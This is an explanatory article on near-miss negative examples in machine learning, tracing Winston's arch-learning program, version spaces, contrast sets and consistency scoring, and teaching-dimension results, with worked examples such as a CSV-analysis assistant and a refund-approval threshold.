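# Near-miss negative examples: how well contrast cases teach AI systems the boundaries of a task

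## What is a near miss, and how is the precision of a boundary measured?

A near miss is an example that falls just outside a concept. It matches a true instance in most respects and differs in one or a few that matter. A grandmother is a near miss for the concept "grandfather", but a bicycle is not. The term goes back to 1970, when Patrick Winston described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from arrangements of blocks. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) still uses the term in Winston's sense.

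Near misses matter because AI systems learn many of their tasks from examples. A system that learns this way has to learn where a task ends as well as what a typical case looks like, and typical cases reveal little about where the task ends. Developers have used near misses and similar examples to train classifiers, search systems and chat assistants, with results ranging from clear gains to harm.

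### One set of examples, several boundaries

Suppose a company gives its assistant a tool for analysing CSV files, the plain-text tables that spreadsheet programs export. To teach the assistant which requests call for the tool, its developers write *positive examples*, which do, and *negative examples*, which do not. The table compares six invented examples against three rules that the assistant might learn. The developers want it to learn the combined rule.

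| Request | Correct label | File rule: names a CSV file | Analysis rule: asks for figures or a chart from a table | Combined rule: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the sales column in sales.csv | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| Chart the monthly totals in sales.csv | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| Write a Fibonacci function | negative | negative | negative | negative |
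| Translate this paragraph into French | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| Convert sales.csv to JSON | negative | **positive** | negative | negative |
| Average the sales column in sales.xlsx | negative | negative | **positive** | negative |

An assistant that saw only the first four requests could settle on any of the three rules, since all of them give the right labels. More negatives of the same kind, such as requests for a poem or a pasta recipe, would not help because they fall outside every rule in the table. The request to convert sales.csv is a near miss that eliminates the file rule, and the request about an Excel workbook is a near miss that eliminates the analysis rule. The Fibonacci request comes from the documentation of Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions that an AI agent loads when a task needs them. The documentation uses it as a weak negative for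 a CSV-analysis skill and calls near misses "the most valuable negative test cases" because they share keywords with the skill but need something different.

The *task boundary* separates the inputs or actions that a task includes from those it excludes, and each of the three rules puts it in a different place. The file rule relies on a *shortcut*, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not define the concept. In the first four requests, the mention of a CSV file predicts the label perfectly. "Chart the monthly totals in sales.csv" and "Convert sales.csv to JSON" form a *contrast pair*, two examples that are alike except for what changes the label. Both mention a CSV file, so the file cannot account for their different labels.

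In the table, two well-chosen negatives achieved what a thousand easy ones could not. This basic argument for near misses is therefore partly about *sample efficiency*, meaning how few labelled examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

The argument assumes that somebody knows the right label. "Convert sales.csv to JSON" is a negative only because the developers decided that their tool does analysis and leaves conversion to something else. To label near misses, developers have to make such decisions explicit, and two careful labellers are probably most likely to disagree on these examples.

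Near misses also correct only boundaries that are too loose. An assistant might learn to accept a request only if it contains ".csv" together with the word "average" or "chart". That rule labels all six requests correctly, but it would reject "Which region is slipping? I've attached the export", which belongs to the tool. No negative example can expose a boundary that is too tight. That requires a *hard positive*, an example that looks unlike the usual positives but still belongs. Similarly, according to the Agent Skills guidance, the most useful positive tests are requests where the skill would help but the wording does not make the connection obvious.

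### Near misses, counterfactual pairs and hard negatives

Several overlapping terms describe negatives that are close to positives, and they are easily confused. A near miss is a negative that closely resembles a positive, regardless of where it came from. A counterfactual pair consists of an existing example and a version that someone edited just enough to flip the label. A *hard* negative is one that a particular model currently scores as close to a positive.

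A single request can fit all these descriptions. "Convert sales.csv to JSON" is a near miss whether a developer finds it in a log of user requests or writes it by editing the request for a chart, but in the second case the two requests are also a counterfactual pair. It is also a hard negative for an assistant that follows the file rule. If further training removes that rule, the request stops being a hard negative but remains a near miss. A hard negative need not be a near miss. "Write a limerick about a file called sales.csv" has little in common with a request for analysis, but an assistant that follows the file rule accepts it, so it is a hard negative for that assistant. Programs can search for hard negatives automatically, which is called hard-negative mining, and what they find depends on the model that does the scoring.

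Rabold and colleagues distinguish quite strictly between near misses and counterfactuals. Their program explains a rule that a computer has already learned, for instance that A is the grandfather of B if A is male, A is a parent of C, and C is a parent of B. It replaces a condition with its opposite and looks for people in the family tree who satisfy the altered rule. If it replaces "male" with "female", it finds a grandmother. Rabold and colleagues call these examples near misses rather than counterfactuals because the program may not invent relatives who are missing from the tree.

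Rabold and colleagues' work also shows that what counts as "one respect" depends on how someone describes the concept. Turning a grandfather into a grandson by reversing the parent relation sounds like one change, but it takes two in the rule because the relation appears there twice. They accept this and leave it to whoever models the domain to define a minimal change.

### Why test accuracy hides an imprecise boundary

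Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a portion of the data that they held back from training. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that the test set shares any systematic gap in the training data, because both come from the same collection, so a model with a simple wrong rule can still score well. They cite SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must judge, among other things, whether one sentence follows from the other (entailment). The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment pairs, in either the training set or the test set. A model can raise its score by using this pattern without learning to recognize entailment.

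Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, found an extreme case in a public dataset for detecting misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of English and Hindi in Latin script. Placeholders had replaced offensive words in the dataset, and a rule that flagged every comment containing a placeholder reached 100% accuracy without any training.

Measuring the precision of a boundary therefore takes test examples from both sides of it, and a score that considers them together. *Contrast consistency* does this. It is the share of contrast groups in which a model labels every member correctly. For a model f and contrast groups G₁ to Gₙ, each containing inputs x with correct labels y:

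**contrast consistency = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ f(x) = y for every (x, y) in Gᵢ ]**

The bracketed term equals 1 if the model gets the whole group right and 0 if it makes any mistake.

Contrast consistency can be far lower than accuracy. In an invented example, a test set for the CSV assistant contains 500 positives that all name a CSV file, 480 easy negatives that don't, and 20 near misses that do. An assistant that accepts every request that names a CSV file errs only on the 20 near misses, so its accuracy is 98%. The developers then edit 100 of the positives into near misses. In 80 they change the action and keep the CSV file, and in 20 they keep the action and substitute another kind of file. The assistant correctly accepts all 100 originals, but it also accepts the 80 edited requests that still name a CSV file. It gets both members right in only 20 of the 100 pairs, so its contrast consistency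 is 20%.

Accuracy on those same 200 requests is 60%, which still overstates how well the assistant does, because accepting every original is enough to get half the requests right. An assistant that accepted everything would score 50% on accuracy and zero on consistency. One that flipped a coin for each request would average 50% on accuracy and 25% on consistency.

Consistency scores from tests with different group sizes are not directly comparable, because the score falls as groups get larger, even if the model stays the same. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets 81% of pairs fully right but only about 66% of groups of four.

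### The first contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues introduced the measure along with the *contrast set*, a cluster of test examples around one original example, the pivot. Formally, it is a sample of the points within some distance ε of the pivot, usually chosen so their labels differ from the pivot's. There is no agreed way to measure that distance for language, so they relied on expert judgement.

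The experts were researchers in natural language processing who knew the datasets well and in most cases had built them. They edited test examples from ten datasets, for tasks that included judging film reviews, parsing grammar and checking sentences against pairs of photographs. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes. The editors worked without seeing a model's answers, which would have biased the edits towards that model's weaknesses. This distinguishes contrast sets from adversarial examples, which are designed to change a model's answer without changing the correct label.

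For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues then took a model at or near the best of its day, trained it on the original data, and tested it on the original and the edited examples. Scores were lower on the edited examples for all ten datasets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The table shows six of the ten. The consistency column counts a set only if the model also got the original right.

| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited examples | Contrast consistency |
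|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM, for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2, sentences about two images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English, grammatical attachment | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The datasets use different metrics and different sizes of contrast set, so the rows do not rank the tasks. Comparisons within a row are more informative. In IMDb, each set pairs an original review with an edited version that has the opposite sentiment. The model misclassified about 6% of the originals and 16% of the edited reviews, and it got at least one review wrong in about 22% of pairs. The first two figures add up almost exactly to the third, so the model hardly ever got both reviews in a pair wrong. Because there are only two labels,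 getting just one wrong means giving both reviews the same label, which the model did in roughly a fifth of pairs even though the edit had reversed the sentiment.

The grammar result shows the same failure more clearly. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase belongs to "demanded". The parser had only two attachments to choose between, so its consistency of 17.3% means that it rarely switched. Yet the same type of parser scored 95.7% on a standard grammar benchmark, where such cases are too rare for the fault to show.

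Gardner and colleagues tested whether the edited examples were simply harder by answering at least 100 originals and their edited partners themselves on four datasets, with different people writing and answering. On IMDb, human scores fell by 0.4 points and the model's by 9.6. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can work out whom a passage refers to, human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so extra difficulty may explain part of the model's drop there. Some of the DROP edits also added reasoning steps, which is different from moving an example across a boundary. But the model scored higher on those edits (67.5) than on edits that changed the order of events (47.3).

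A high consistency score is weaker evidence than a low one. Any failure proves that the model's boundary is wrong somewhere near the pivot. But editors can write only a few of the possible examples around each pivot, so a model that passes may still fail on nearby examples that weren't tested. Gardner and colleagues likewise describe contrast sets as having only "negative predictive power".

### Where current models stand

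Consistency can rank systems differently from accuracy. After discarding the flawed Hinglish dataset, Yadav and Bhardwaj built a new one around 163 contrast pairs, many of which set a slur used against a woman beside a sentence condemning the same slur. A simple model with six hand-picked cues reached 83% accuracy and a learned word list only 77%, but the word list labelled both sentences correctly in more of the pairs, 63% against 59%. A frontier language model labelled every pair correctly, which suggests that short template sentences of this kind are no longer difficult for the strongest systems.

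*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. A model tries each question four times and passes a family only if all 16 answers are right. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8% of families. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

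A rule this strict makes some drop inevitable. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, will get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The top five did much better than that, so their errors must cluster in particular families.

Each of these families has one seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The families are not contrast sets in the full sense, because not all the variants change the correct answer. A model may fail a family because it answered a reworded question differently or slipped on one try out of four, and neither means that it put a task boundary in the wrong place. Mistakes of visual perception, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers, so many of the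 failures were unrelated to boundaries.

Kelly and colleagues also used models to choose their questions, which Gardner and colleagues avoided. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often these models get everyday questions wrong. The comparison between the two ways of scoring is more reliable, since both use the same questions.

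## How did the first near-miss programs learn?

Winston described his block-learning program in his 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, and in a 1975 book chapter with the same title. The arch example below comes from Minsky and Papert's *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), which covers work at the same laboratory.

### Learning "arch" from four scenes

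The program turned each scene into a network. Each block became a node, and labelled links recorded its properties ("brick", "standing") and its relations to other blocks ("supports", "touches", "left of"). Because all positions were relative, two arches that looked quite different could have the same network.

When a new scene arrived, the program matched the scene's network against the stored description, using rules of thumb to work out which blocks corresponded, and listed the differences between the matched parts. If the teacher said that the scene was an arch, the differences had to be harmless, so the program loosened its description just enough to allow them. If the teacher said that it was not an arch, at least one difference had to be the reason it wasn't, so the program marked a relation as required ("must") or forbidden ("must not").

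| Scene | Label | Description of "arch" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A brick rests on two upright bricks with a gap between them | arch | The top is a brick. The uprights support it. They do not touch. |
| 2. The same, but the uprights touch | not an arch | The top is a brick. The uprights support it. They **must not** touch. |
| 3. As scene 1, but the uprights do not support the top | not an arch | The top is a brick. The uprights **must** support it. They must not touch. |
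| 4. As scene 1, but the top is a wedge | arch | The top is a **prism**. The uprights must support it. They must not touch. |

Before it received the label for scene 2, the program classified the scene as an arch, because "arch" was the closest description in its memory. Scene 2 was therefore a hard negative for the program as well as a near miss.

In scene 4, the program replaced "brick" with "prism", the smallest class in its memory that contained both bricks and wedges, rather than with "brick or wedge". If the teacher had then shown it an arch with a pyramid on top, it would have replaced "prism" with "object", the class of all solid bodies. How far the program generalized from one positive example thus depended on which classes it already had.

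Once the program had learned the concept, it could use it to describe new scenes. Minsky and Papert give the example of a scene with nine blocks, which the program would have described as an almost useless tangle of relations before it learned "arch" and much more simply afterwards.

### Why a near miss should differ in one respect

Suppose the second scene had differed from the first in two ways, with uprights that touch and a wedge on top. The teacher says this is not an arch. The program cannot determine which difference is responsible, as it could if there were only one. If it picks the wedge, it will add a rule that the top must not be a wedge, and it will then wrongly reject scene 4.

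As Porter explains in *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning* (1983), a program can learn from a positive example that differs from the description in any number of ways, as long as the program can still match the parts, because all the differences must be harmless. A negative example shows only that at least one difference matters.

Winston's rule, as Porter states it, was that a near miss differs in one feature from the learner's *current description*. This is stricter than requiring a near miss to resemble some positive example, and the same scene can be a near miss at one stage but not at another. After scene 1, either the wedge or the contact could be the reason that the scene with touching uprights and a wedge on top is a negative example. After scene 4, the program has learned that a wedge is allowed, so the reason must be the contact.

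Small differences also made matching easier. The number of ways to pair up the parts of two networks grows very quickly. For example, four parts of a description can be assigned to four of the seven objects in a scene in 840 ways. Winston largely avoided this problem by expecting the teacher to present scenes that differed little from the description.

Even so, the arch scenes do not strictly follow the one-difference rule. Scene 3 loses two support relations, one for each upright. A later encoding of an arch by Alan Bundy at Edinburgh also records contact between the top and each upright, once in each direction, so lifting the top away would remove six entries, though a person sees only one change. Rabold and colleagues met the same difficulty when one change to a family relation required two changes to a rule. Winston's program needed priorities to decide which differences mattered most,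 and Minsky and Papert say that, for building with blocks, support and contact should outrank colour and particular shapes.

### Narrowing from both sides

Winston's program kept a single description and revised it. Tom Mitchell's version-space method, developed later in the 1970s, keeps track of every description that could still be right. VanLehn (1989), in *Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts*, defines the *version space* as the set of all concepts that agree with the examples so far:

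**V = { c : c matches every positive example and no negative example }**

A learner can keep track of all these concepts by storing only two boundaries: S, the most specific members of V, and G, the most general. Every concept in V lies between a member of S and a member of G. A positive example can make S more general, and a negative example can make G more specific. When S and G contain the same single concept, it is the only one left in V.

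If the language has only three features, the concepts that fit the arch sequence are easy to count. A concept may require the uprights to be apart or ignore whether they touch. It may require support or ignore it. It may require the top to be a brick, require it to be a prism, or allow any object. After scene 1, this gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible concepts.

| After | Most specific description | Most general description | Concepts left |
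|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1 | brick on top, supported, uprights apart | anything | 12 |
| Scene 2 (near miss) | unchanged | uprights apart | 6 |
| Scene 3 (near miss) | unchanged | uprights apart, top supported | 3 |
| Scene 4 (positive) | prism on top, supported, uprights apart | unchanged | 2 |

It remains unclear whether the top must be a prism. A scene that has a pyramid on top but is otherwise an arch would settle this, whichever label the teacher gave it. Winston's program stored "prism" but did not mark it as a "must", so Minsky and Papert expected that it would probably accept some other shapes on top.

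The count also shows that a negative example eliminates fewer concepts when it has more differences. Scene 2 eliminates six of the 12 concepts. If the top were also a wedge, the scene would eliminate only four, because it would no longer rule out concepts that have no rule about contact but require a brick. If the top were both a wedge and unsupported, the scene would eliminate just two. A negative rules out only the concepts whose requirements it meets, and each additional difference can violate another requirement.

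After the scene with touching uprights and a wedge, G contains two descriptions, "uprights apart" and "brick on top". The version-space learner keeps both until another example eliminates one, so it does not have to guess between them, but storing and updating the alternatives can take a lot of memory and computation.

VanLehn ran into this difficulty with Sierra, a program that learned procedures from examples. After a negative example, Sierra had to find every minimal way to tighten a description that was too general. For descriptions built from relations, this problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Sierra often took 30 hours or more to process a few negative examples. VanLehn cut this to a minute or two by changing how the program represented the possible matches, although the number of combinations could still grow exponentially. Near misses shrink the search itself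 because, once the parts are matched, a single difference leaves only one feature to tighten.

### When the order of examples matters

Minsky and Papert warned that examples in the wrong order could send Winston's program "irreparably off the track". Young, Plotkin and Linz (1977), in *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task*, worked out when order matters. They argued that Winston's program was an attempt at a "focusing strategy", which psychologists had described in the 1950s for learning from one example at a time. They extended that strategy to features arranged in hierarchies.

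Their learner keeps two markers on each feature. The lower marker shows how general the concept must be to include the positives so far. The upper marker shows how general it can still be. Bundy's manual *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (1981), which documents a working version, illustrates this with a feature for contact between two blocks:

- any relation
  - separate
  - touching
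    - marrying
    - abutting

"Marrying" and "abutting" are both kinds of "touching". Suppose the lower marker is at "marrying", the only relation in the positives so far, and the upper marker is at "any relation". In a new scene, the blocks abut. This falls in the grey area between the markers, so the program needs the label. If the scene is a positive, the lower marker moves up to "touching". If it is a near miss on this feature alone, the upper marker moves down to "marrying", because "touching" would still include the bad example. The markers then coincide, and the feature is settled.

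Young and colleagues proved several results about this procedure, under suitable assumptions. Its description always agrees with the examples seen so far, and with enough data it learns the right concept. Positive examples move only the lower markers, and negative examples move only the upper ones. The order of the examples does not affect the outcome, but if all the positives come before all the negatives, the learner never has to undo an earlier choice.

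The scene with touching uprights and a wedge on top shows why positives should come first. If it arrives straight after scene 1, both contact and shape are in the grey area, and the learner has to choose which upper marker to lower. If it chooses shape and restricts the top to bricks, the arch with a wedge will later force the lower marker for shape up to "prism", above the upper marker. The learner must then resolve this contradiction by going back and lowering the upper marker for contact instead. If the arch with a wedge had come first, the lower marker for shape would already have covered "wedge", and contact would have been the only possible explanation.

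Despite the result about positives, a negative can remain ambiguous after the learner has seen every positive example. If none of the arches shown had a pyramid on top, a structure with touching uprights and a pyramid could be a non-arch because of either feature. The learner can exclude pyramids without contradicting any example, even though some arches may have them. Avoiding back-up guarantees a description that fits the examples, but whether it is the intended description depends on which examples the teacher chose.

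### What the early programs needed

Winston's program depended heavily on its teacher. According to Porter, the teacher had to know the program's current description of the concept, what it was supposed to learn and how it made revisions. The program did not check a new description against earlier examples, so the new description might not fit them. The teacher therefore had to move in small steps and use later scenes to correct any errors.

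Minsky and Papert thought that a child might learn without a teacher. They imagined a child who builds obstacles for a toy car and wants one that is neither trivial nor impossible to get past. Touching uprights leave no way through, and a structure without a supported top is too easy, so the child can label each structure by whether it meets that goal. But they conceded that the child would need to build plausible structures and have some idea of why each one failed. They did not expect a child to succeed in only four attempts.

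Even well-chosen near misses cannot make up for a feature that a program has no way to represent. Winston's program could recognize contact and support from the start, and the user of the Edinburgh program had to define the hierarchies for shape, contact, orientation, direction and support before any learning began. The description that Winston's program learned does not explicitly include a passage or hole, which is arguably the point of an arch. The program represented the problem with scene 2 as contact between two blocks, whereas a person might have said that there was no longer a way through.

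Wrong labels were another weakness. If a teacher mistakenly labelled scene 2 as an arch, Winston's program would treat contact between the uprights as harmless. Porter calls the program highly sensitive to such noise, for the same reasons that it depended on its teacher. A version-space learner can at least detect contradictory labels, because they eventually make its two boundaries cross. Mitchell also designed a variant that keeps extra boundaries, each allowing for a certain number of mislabelled examples. The Edinburgh program was less robust. According to Bundy, if it found contradictory evidence, it would report this, try to revise an earlier choice and then "collapse in a heap".

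These programs mainly learned conjunctions, concepts in which all the conditions must hold together. Winston's program could mark a relation as optional, but this is a weak substitute for "either this set of conditions or that one". A suspension bridge and a beam bridge are both bridges, but a description loose enough to cover both may also admit things that are not bridges. Connell and Brady (1985), in *Generating and Generalizing Models of Visual Objects*, relaxed this limit by heavily modifying a later program of Winston's so that it could learn concepts with alternatives from positive examples alone.

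### A program that finds its own near misses

In *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* (2010), McLure, Friedman and Forbus tried to remove two of these limits. Their system searches for near misses among the examples it has already seen, and it can store several descriptions of one concept, such as one for suspension bridges and another for beam bridges.

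The system learns from sketches. The person who draws a sketch labels its parts, for instance as bones or blocks, and software works out spatial relations such as "above" and "touches". When the system receives a labelled positive, it merges the example with similar positives and searches the stored negatives for a close match. When it receives a negative, it searches for the closest positive or merged description. If the positive and negative are similar enough, the system treats them as a near miss and turns their differences into two kinds of hypothesis. An *inclusion hypothesis* lists what an example may need to belong, and an *exclusion hypothesis* lists what may disqualify it.

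These pairs can differ in more than one respect. In one pair, the positive is an arch with a wedge on top, and the negative has a block on top and touching uprights. Winston would have avoided this pair. McLure and colleagues' system provisionally assumes that every difference matters, so it hypothesizes that an arch needs a wedge on top and that a structure with both a block on top and touching uprights is not an arch.

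Later positive examples correct the mistake. When the system merges this arch with one that has a block on top, the merged description no longer specifies either shape, so the system drops the requirement for a wedge but still excludes adjacent, touching uprights. As in the Edinburgh result, positives show which differences are harmless, but here the system makes the error first and can repair it only if it later receives a suitable positive.

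McLure and colleagues tested the system on 44 sketches of arches, bridges, triangles, squares, and skeletal arms and legs. Sixteen were false arches, triangles or squares that closely resembled the real ones. In each of four rounds, the system trained on 33 sketches and classified the other 11, so that every sketch was tested once. For comparison, the researchers also switched off the near-miss analysis and had the system classify by similarity alone.

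| | Similarity alone | With near-miss analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 86% |
| Non-members accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Members rejected | 1 | 4 |

Near-miss analysis removed six of the eight false acceptances, as intended, but it also added three false rejections because some hypotheses were too strict. The net gain was three sketches out of 44, which is too few to estimate the benefit reliably. McLure and colleagues expected that more training examples would loosen the strict hypotheses.

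The system also still depended partly on a teacher. It found the pairs by itself, but the researchers had supplied the false arches, triangles and squares and labelled them as negatives. With retrieval, a teacher doesn't have to present each near miss at the right moment, but the near misses still have to be in the data.

McLure, Friedman and Forbus report in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015) that a successor system again outperformed generalization without near misses, this time on sketches and on maps from strategy games. In a 2019 dissertation, however, McLure found that criteria from near misses improved classification only "in moderation". Accuracy was higher and more stable when McLure built on the same kind of analogical generalization with support vector machines, which learn a boundary by weighing many features together.

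## How many examples can a near miss save in theory?

Learning theorists have worked out how many examples a well-chosen near miss can save when the concept is simple, every label is correct and the learner knows the set of possible concepts in advance. The saving depends on who chooses the examples and what the learner knows about how they were chosen.

### Finding a threshold

Suppose an assistant has to learn which refunds need a manager's approval. The rule is a single limit between $0 and $1,000. The limit is $420, but the assistant doesn't know this. It can get examples in three ways.

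- **Random draws.** The assistant sees past refunds of random sizes with the correct decisions. The limit must lie in the gap between the largest refund that needed no approval and the smallest that did. After n draws, this gap is on average about 2/n of the whole range, so the number of draws needed to bring the error down to ε is of order 1/ε.
- **Chosen queries.** The assistant asks about $500, learns that this needs approval, asks about $250, and so on. Each answer halves the gap, so the number of queries is of order log(1/ε). This is called active learning, and learning from random draws is called passive learning.
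- **A teacher.** Someone who knows the limit shows the assistant that $419 needs no approval and $421 does. As *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) points out, two examples are enough whatever the value of ε, because the teacher can simply move them closer together.

The table assumes that the assistant guesses the middle of the gap. For random draws, the table gives the number of draws at which the average gap is narrow enough.

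| Permitted error | Random draws | Chosen queries | Teacher's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | about 100 | 6 | 2 |
| $1 | about 1,000 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 cent | about 100,000 | 16 | 2 |

The first row matches a demonstration in MIT's lecture *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, where active learning found a boundary in about six rounds and random sampling took close to 100. The lecture also explains why developers rarely get the full benefit with large models. Retraining after every label costs too much, so they label examples in batches, and the examples the current model ranks as most useful may be near-duplicates of each other.

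A learner that chooses its own queries cannot match the teacher because it must choose each question before knowing the answer. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) measures the difference in bits, where one bit halves the possibilities. If the assistant first asks about $100, there is a 10% chance that the limit is lower, which would eliminate 90% of the range (3.3 bits), and a 90% chance that the answer eliminates only 10% (0.15 bits). That averages 0.47 bits, while an even split gives one bit, the highest average for any question. The teacher already knows the limit, so the refunds of $419 and $421 eliminate 99.8% of the range, or about nine bits.

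### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined a general measure of how few examples a teacher needs. A teaching set for a concept is a set of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other in the class. The *teaching dimension* of a class C is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever concept is hardest to teach:

**TD(C) = max over c in C of min { |T| : c is the only concept in C that agrees with T }**

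The teacher has to shrink the version space to a single concept. The definition assumes that the class contains the target, that the teacher knows the target and that the learner never keeps a concept that contradicts an example. The teacher knows nothing else about how the learner works, so the examples must work for every learner of this kind. Goldman and Kearns imposed this requirement to prevent collusion. Without it, the teacher and learner could number all the concepts and examples in advance, and the teacher could show example 57 to mean concept 57.

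Under this strict definition, $419 and $421 do not teach the refund limit, because they leave every limit between them possible. Liu and Zhu point out in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) that a threshold on a continuous line has an infinite teaching dimension. If the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10, the teaching dimension is two. For example, a negative at 8 and a positive at 9 leave only one possible threshold.

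### Ten features and four examples

The saving is easier to see with a concept that has several conditions. Suppose every request has ten yes/no features, and 1110000000 stands for a request in which the first three are present and the rest absent. The target concept is "features 1, 2 and 3 are all present". The learner considers only rules that require some set of features to be present. Each feature is either required or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules, including one that requires nothing.

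| Example | Label | What the learner can conclude | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110000000 | positive | Features 4 to 10 are unnecessary | 8 |
| 0110000000 | negative | Feature 1 is necessary | 4 |
| 1010000000 | negative | Feature 2 is necessary | 2 |
| 1100000000 | negative | Feature 3 is necessary | 1 |

The positive example eliminates 1,016 rules, far more than the near misses do. But the seven wrong rules that remain are all too loose, so no positive example can eliminate them.

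Goldman and Kearns proved that no smaller set would work. Without a positive, the rule that requires all ten features would still fit. Two negatives are too few because the learner could choose one necessary feature missing from each and require only those. That rule would reject both negatives and accept every positive, but it would include at most two of the three necessary features. In general, a target with r necessary features takes r + 1 examples, or r if all the features are necessary.

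Now suppose the examples are random and each feature has an even chance of being present. A negative can prove that feature 1 is necessary only if it lacks feature 1 and has features 2 and 3. One draw in eight meets this condition, and the same is true for each of the other two features. Seeing all three kinds of negative takes an average of 8/3 + 8/2 + 8/1, or about 15 draws. The learner also needs to see each of features 4 to 10 absent from at least one positive, which takes about 34 draws on average. Meeting both conditions takes about 36.

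A learner that chooses its own queries needs ten queries. It can start from a request with every feature and get a yes/no answer for the request with each feature removed in turn. No method needs fewer in the worst case, because telling 1,024 rules apart takes at least ten yes/no answers.

The advantage of chosen near misses grows with the number of conditions. If the target had six necessary features, the teacher would need seven examples. Random sampling would take about 157 draws just to produce the six kinds of near miss, because each would appear on average once in 64 draws.

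### When a teacher cannot save much

These savings depend heavily on which rules the learner considers. If a rule can also require a feature to be absent, then "features 1, 2 and 3 present and feature 4 absent" still fits the four examples. That rule is too narrow, so the teacher has to add a hard positive, such as 1111111111. If the learner considers every possible way to label the 1,024 inputs, the teacher has to show every input, since any unseen one could have either label.

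Even a small class of concepts can take many examples to teach. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) describes a class in which each concept contains one item or none. Suppose the assistant knows that at most one of 1,000 customers is exempt from the refund limit. A teacher can identify an exempt customer with one example. But if nobody is exempt, the teacher has to show all 1,000 customers as negatives, because each negative rules out only one possible exception.

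*On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proved that some natural classes, including the class of moderately long rules built from "and" and "or", have an exponential teaching dimension. The best examples can also be hard to find. Goldman and Kearns showed that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard in general, although a simple greedy method finds one whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

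### A contrast with every query

*Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) combines chosen queries with near misses. In its model, the learner asks for the label of an example. An oracle, which gives correct answers, returns the label and a second example that has the opposite label. The learner then updates its version space and asks again.

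They compared two rules for choosing the second example. Under the first, the oracle returns the *closest* example with the opposite label. Under the second, the learner names a distance, and the oracle returns any *nearby* example with the opposite label within that distance, or reports that there is none. The analysis assumes the oracle makes the least helpful choice its rule allows. The table shows how the number of queries grows, except where the last column gives exact numbers.

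| Concept | Label only | With a nearby contrast | With the closest contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a line | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) | 1 |
| Rectangle in k dimensions | k·log(1/ε) | at least log(1/ε), at most log(k/ε) | 2 |
| Set of necessary features, out of m | m | log m | 1 |

In the refund example, the assistant can ask for the refund closest to $0 that needs approval. That refund is right at the limit, so one query is enough to find the limit. With the nearby rule, the assistant might ask for a refund within $500 of $0 that needs approval. The oracle can return $500, which shows only that the limit is no higher than $500, so the assistant has to go back to halving the range of possible limits.

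A rectangle is a concept with a lower and an upper limit on each of k quantities. Suppose the learner asks about the point where every quantity has its lowest possible value. The closest point in the rectangle is its bottom corner, which gives all k lower limits at once. A second query at the opposite extreme gives the upper limits. For comparison, Goldman and Kearns's teacher needs 2 + 2k examples for a rectangle on a grid: two opposite corners and a near miss just beyond each side.

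Nearby contrasts help with rectangles. The learner can use binary search to estimate the distance to the bottom corner, and once the estimate is nearly right, any point the oracle returns must be close to that corner. One search therefore finds all k lower limits, whereas a learner with only labels has to search for each separately.

### What the learner infers from the choice

In the ten-feature example, a single query answered with the closest contrast identifies the rule, which took the teacher four examples. The learner asks about 0000000000, and the oracle answers that it is negative and that the closest positive is 1110000000. The two labels alone leave seven possible rules, one for each non-empty subset of features 1, 2 and 3. But if only features 1 and 2 were necessary, the oracle would have returned 1100000000, which is closer. The same reasoning eliminates every other rule except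 the target.

The extra power comes from the learner knowing how the oracle chose the contrast. In Mansouri and colleagues' model, the learner discards a concept if it contradicts a label or if the oracle would have shown a different contrast had that concept been the target. They acknowledge that assuming this knowledge is often unrealistic, but a learner can have it in program synthesis, where software writes a program and a checker looks for inputs on which the program fails. If the checker always returns the smallest such input, the synthesizer can rule out every program that, if correct, would have led to a smaller failing input.

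Mansouri and colleagues prove that if designers can choose any rule for selecting contrasts, the contrast can encode the concept's name, and one query can then identify any concept in an infinite list. Goldman and Kearns wanted to prevent this kind of collusion. Mansouri and colleagues therefore focus on natural measures of distance.

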